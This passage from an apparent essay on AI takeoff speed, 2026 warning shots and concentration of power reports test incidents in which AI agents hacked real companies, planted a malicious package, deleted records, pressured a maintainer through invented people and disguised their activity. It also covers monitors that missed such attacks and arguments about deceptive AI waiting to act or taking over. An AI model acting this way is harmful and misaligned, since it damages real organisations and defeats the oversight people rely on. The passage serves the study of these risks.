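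- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real. In most of Anthropic's reruns, it carried on.
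- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

Anthropic's view of these cases changed over the summer. In July, it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, it had decided that Claude was misaligned in two ways. The models tended to explain away signs that the internet was real, and they would risk harm to finish a task. When researchers edited Mythos 5's surroundings to look more clearly real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

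The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

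The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use. But it admitted that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

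#### How long it took to notice

| Incident | When it began | When the organisation understood it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Seven months |
| OpenAI's agents | May | 19–20 July | Ten weeks |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |

OpenAI could have caught its agents much sooner. An internal team saw some of them using the message board and the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know what this meant. Staff rebuilt the software store, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. OpenAI already had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company thinks the current version of that system would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging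 Face.

Nolan reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in by itself days before OpenAI worked out who was responsible. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that other people's defences can help stop a rogue system. AISI was quick because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

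Better monitoring won't catch everything. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated.

OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", which seems fair. But the year's incidents are mostly warnings about reckless agents that will do almost anything to finish a task. Anthropic found no sign in its cases that Claude was pursuing goals beyond the task, coordinating with other agents or evading oversight. Some of OpenAI's agents went further, and stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and passwords for the group. Still, none of these incidents shows how an influence-seeking system would behave, or whether it would give any warning.

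### Slowing down together or alone

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the reluctance of companies and countries to slow down alone, according to the text Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

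The signers seem to put *h* in the five-company example between 2 and 10. They are worried enough to want a joint slowdown to be possible, but not worried enough for each company to stop by itself.

OpenAI did slow down slightly on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The company also postponed its largest planned training run of that kind until it had more evidence of alignment. It now requires much more monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns.

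OpenAI's two-week pause is evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument, in which no company can slow down at all without falling behind. OpenAI stayed near the front, and in mid-November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked its new GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had selfish reasons to take it. Its agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, so carrying on as before would have been dangerous for the company.

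Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same article warns that nothing guarantees that OpenAI or Anthropic will give themselves enough time in the future, and lists several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI.

A broader agreement was harder to reach. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of other major developers backed him. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

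The plaintiffs had not shown that any such agreement existed, but companies that agree to slow down together may be sued, while a company that slows down alone may lose customers. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

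### What governments did after the summer

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the companies to coordinate on slowing down, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

States already had some binding rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. Such laws can make warnings harder to hide, but having to tell the public about a danger does not mean having to stop. California and New York acted before the summer's incidents, so their laws were not a response to them.

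The United States and China made less definite progress. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary also said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

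On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web pointed out that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The American midterm elections may matter more in the end. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it didn't think AI had decided many races. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

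In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that such a law require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter article *AI: Pacing 2.0* (3 December 2026). This voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei proposed for all developers, which fits the idea that a company will do more if its rivals have to do the same.

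*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. That suspicion makes warnings from AI companies less persuasive, even though the companies often have the best evidence.

| Response in 2026 | Kind of response | What changed in practice |
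|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Company policy | Removed a pledge to pause |
| Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models | Binding | Delayed or suspended models for a time |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Statement | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's pause | Voluntary action | Stopped some training for two weeks and delayed a larger run |
| US–China talks | Statements and a planned dialogue | A channel for incidents, but no published limits |
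| Paris Call | Voluntary promises | No deadlines |
| Amodei's proposals | Proposed law | A 14-day wait at Anthropic only |

People noticed the danger, and many agreed it was serious. They were much slower to accept lasting limits, and the only government action here that held back particular models came before the break-ins were public. Someone worried about competition would expect roughly this. But the incidents got a great deal of attention even though they did little damage, which weakens Christiano's concern that people need a medium-sized disaster before they take warnings seriously.

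### Why 2026 can't settle the question

A limited response may have been about right for these incidents. Most of the damage was small, and developers could make obvious repairs, such as disconnecting the tests from the internet and turning the monitors on. We can't tell from these incidents how governments would respond to a failure that killed people or shut down a power grid. For Carlsmith's band, we can infer only that, in 2026, a failure had to be more frightening than these to bring a worldwide halt.

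It is also unclear how much time institutions have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. New laws in 2027 would be a fairly quick response to the summer's break-ins by Congress's usual standards. They would come soon enough if AI capable of taking over is ten years away, but perhaps too late if it is one year away.

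The list of warnings is probably incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January break-in. The company found it only in August, while gathering files for METR, an independent group it had asked to investigate the other three incidents. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but outsiders have no comparable count for the rest of the industry.

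## Whether gradual progress leaves time and keeps power spread out

A continuous takeoff can still leave people little time to react, because a smooth curve can be very steep. It can also let one project gain far more power than the others, because even a small lead can matter a great deal when technology is changing quickly.

### How steep a smooth takeoff could be

Tom Davidson modelled how fast AI would improve once it could help to improve itself. He forecast that it would take three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) counts a task if a business could profitably hand it over to AI with less than a year's reorganisation, even if no business has done so.

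The length of takeoff then depends on how big the gap is and how fast AI crosses it. Davidson guessed that AI able to do everything would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20 percent. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the computing an algorithm needs doubles effective compute. He expected the effective compute of the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take nearly six years at fivefold growth and two years at a hundredfold. Crossing it in three years would require growth of about 21.5-fold a year (21.5³ ≈ 10,000).

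He thought growth could be that fast because investors would spend heavily and AI would do much of the research. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first AGI could immediately run a huge number of copies. In one calculation quoted by Astral Codex Ten, 100 million copies working on AI software double its efficiency in about a month instead of two years.

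None of this requires a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Davidson estimated that a continuous takeoff had about a 15 percent chance of lasting less than a year and a 40 percent chance of lasting more than five. His main reason for expecting a longer one was that AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it might master the easiest 20 percent of tasks long before the rest.

A longer takeoff can also leave people less time before it starts. In Davidson's model, if AGI is equally hard to build either way, a takeoff two years longer brings AI that can do everything about three years sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up the research. Takeoff itself would then start about five years sooner, although people would have more time during it to study fairly capable AI.

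### What forecasters expect now

Davidson's model put human-level AI in the early 2040s, but most newer forecasts are much earlier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) bases the forecast in its title on a model with only eight parameters. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

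In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

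Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. A miss that big is a reason to doubt the model's new dates too. But the short forecast doesn't depend on further acceleration, because one of their simpler methods extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and still reaches the milestone by the end of 2027.

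Others are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts that chance at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

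Part of the disagreement is about research that is hard to check. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, partly because it has improved so quickly on problems whose answers can be checked. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, distinguishes the skill of getting a good test result to hold up in a larger experiment from the skill of knowing whether the result measures anything valuable. The model predicts AI better than top experts at virtually everything in June 2027 if AI learns both skills equally fast, and in February 2029 if it learns the second much more slowly.

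Christiano now thinks there is very little time left. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies move as fast as they can.

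### What the present pace leaves undecided

Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar environments, also rose very quickly. The best models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent.

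Epoch AI, a research group, found that models were much less able to do original research. In October it reported on two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

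The Anthropic figures leave the timing open, even if progress stays smooth. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 99 percent in early 2028. If the ratio of that work to the rest instead keeps growing by the same factor each month, the share will reach 99 percent around June 2027. Neither projection allows for the last few tasks being much harder than the rest, which Epoch's result makes plausible.

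### Whether the time would be enough

Even with a reliable date, we wouldn't know whether people have enough time, because nobody knows how much they need. A commenter in one online debate argued that if takeoff lasts N years and safety research takes N + 1, that is bad even if N is large. Every developer with a supercomputer also has to understand the results and apply them, which could take a long time, since evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win wide acceptance.

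Someone replied that concern about biased AI had become mainstream in about five years. The first commenter answered that agreeing on a problem is easier than agreeing on a solution. Bridge engineers have established rules that everyone follows, but the commenter saw nothing comparable for bias in AI.

AI could speed up safety research too, but some steps may stay slow. Suppose dangerous AI is seven years away at today's pace, while safety needs five years of research and one year to get every developer to adopt the results. Safety would be ready a year early. If AI makes both AI development and safety research five times faster but adoption still takes a year, dangerous AI arrives in 1.4 years and safety is ready in two, about seven months too late.

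### Smooth progress and a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure

Christiano's test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before the start of the first one-year doubling. That requires growth of about 19 percent a year for four years, and world output has not begun to grow that fast. If the first one-year doubling started in January 2031, the four-year doubling would have to start next month. An earlier community forecast in Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) gave a slow takeoff a 57 percent chance. Anyone who now expects superintelligence within a few years, and explosive growth soon after it, has reason to give a slow takeoff a lower chance.

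This is compatible with smooth progress in AI, because businesses take time to use what AI can do. Davidson guessed that, if AI was aligned, its use would take about ten years to grow from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, compared with three years for the corresponding growth in its abilities. By the time AI had a large effect on world output, it might already be far more capable than people.

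Davidson also gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy, roughly 3 percent of output at the time.

Output could also grow slowly after AI became dangerous. In the growth model behind *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's work, even unlimited machine thinking raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more factories and equipment. The world could therefore pass Christiano's test, with four years of strong growth before the first one-year doubling, even if AI was already capable of taking over before that growth began.

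Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't worried about catastrophe expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. She proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress at the old pace these fields would make each year if AI did all the scientists' thinking. A low number would mean that AI needed human workers and factories for longer. It would be less reassuring about hacking or persuasion, which don't need new factories.

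### How much a small lead is worth

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* uses the example of rifles to show that a technology can improve gradually and still help a few nations conquer much of the world. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project could similarly gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress is gradual.

He started from Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage, and technology projects often have leads that long. Spying and leaks might not speed up as much. He put the chance that one project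 would be able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had assumed that a one-year lead would stay a one-year lead as progress sped up. But if everyone is making discoveries ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret discoveries to stay a year ahead.

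In the example below, progress becomes ten times faster. The leader keeps its one-year lead if both projects rely entirely on their own discoveries, because the second project speeds up in the same way a year later. The lead shrinks if most discoveries are public, because both projects get those at the same time.

| | Before the speed-up | After, with all discoveries secret | After, with most discoveries public |
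|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries the rival gains each year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leader's head start in discoveries | 100 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Leader's head start in time | 1 year | 1 year | 6 weeks |
| Head start needed to dominate | 30 years | 3 years | 3 years |

When most discoveries are public, the leader is hardly closer to dominating than before. Kokotajlo accepted that this strongly favours the gradualists when research is spread among many projects. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and that it would probably be enough for one company to be doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of takeoff. As AI does more of a company's research, more of its discoveries may come from inside, which would move the world towards the middle column.

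Christiano's main reply was that a company has to trade. If it keeps its inventions to itself, it earns less than its competitors and can't afford as many chips. Wei Dai pointed out that a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but thought this much less likely for a company. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was mainly imagining a company that took over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than by war. The company's own AI might have taken over the company first.

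#### How close rivals are in 2026

Rivals have stayed fairly close so far. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found a gap of about four months between the best Chinese and American models on one broad index. It suggested that the index probably understated the gap, because four months would have meant that China already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which seemed false.

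By Kokotajlo's reasoning, a six-month lead would match a 30-year lead in the industrial era only if progress were 60 times as fast as it was then. Nobody has measured a speedup close to that. But comparisons of released models can't show how far ahead a company is internally, because companies have stronger models they haven't released.

A small lead also gives a careful developer little time to stop. The 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposed would use up most of a three-month lead. A developer further ahead could wait longer without losing its lead, but would also be closer to dominating everyone else.

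Patel reports that Christiano wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. The theft would keep power more evenly divided between countries, but both countries might then depend on the same misaligned AI.

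### Many systems with the same fault

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued that the most advanced AI systems would probably be very similar, even in a slow takeoff with many organisations. Training an AI costs much more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing system. A government that distrusts foreign AI might train its own, but it will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt would be very expensive. If the first advanced system helps to build later ones, they may have the same faults.

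Hubinger concluded that these systems would probably be either all aligned or all misaligned, and he thought similar systems would cooperate easily. Competition might push a deceptive AI to act too early and get caught, but it could wait if its rivals and successors shared its goals. Getting the first advanced system right would then be critical, much as it would be after a sudden jump.

Similarity between AI systems also has advantages. Suppose five developers each have a 20 percent chance of building a misaligned system. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is about 67 percent, but the chance that all five are is only 0.03 percent. If the systems are identical, both chances are 20 percent. Similarity therefore lowers the risk if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but raises it greatly if people are relying on aligned systems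 to stop misaligned ones.

One critic replied that systems with similar designs could still have different goals, because developers give them extra training for different jobs. Hubinger thought this training would mostly determine which job a very general AI did, without changing whether it was really trying to do it. The critic also pointed out that people are very alike yet often fail to cooperate, and that even identical AI systems could come into conflict if each served a different person. Even if all the systems were similar, some might be bad enough at deception for people to catch them.

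Today's models share some faults but not others. Models from four companies were involved in the break-ins of 2026. But in the shared-budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents often interfered with other users' jobs, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did.
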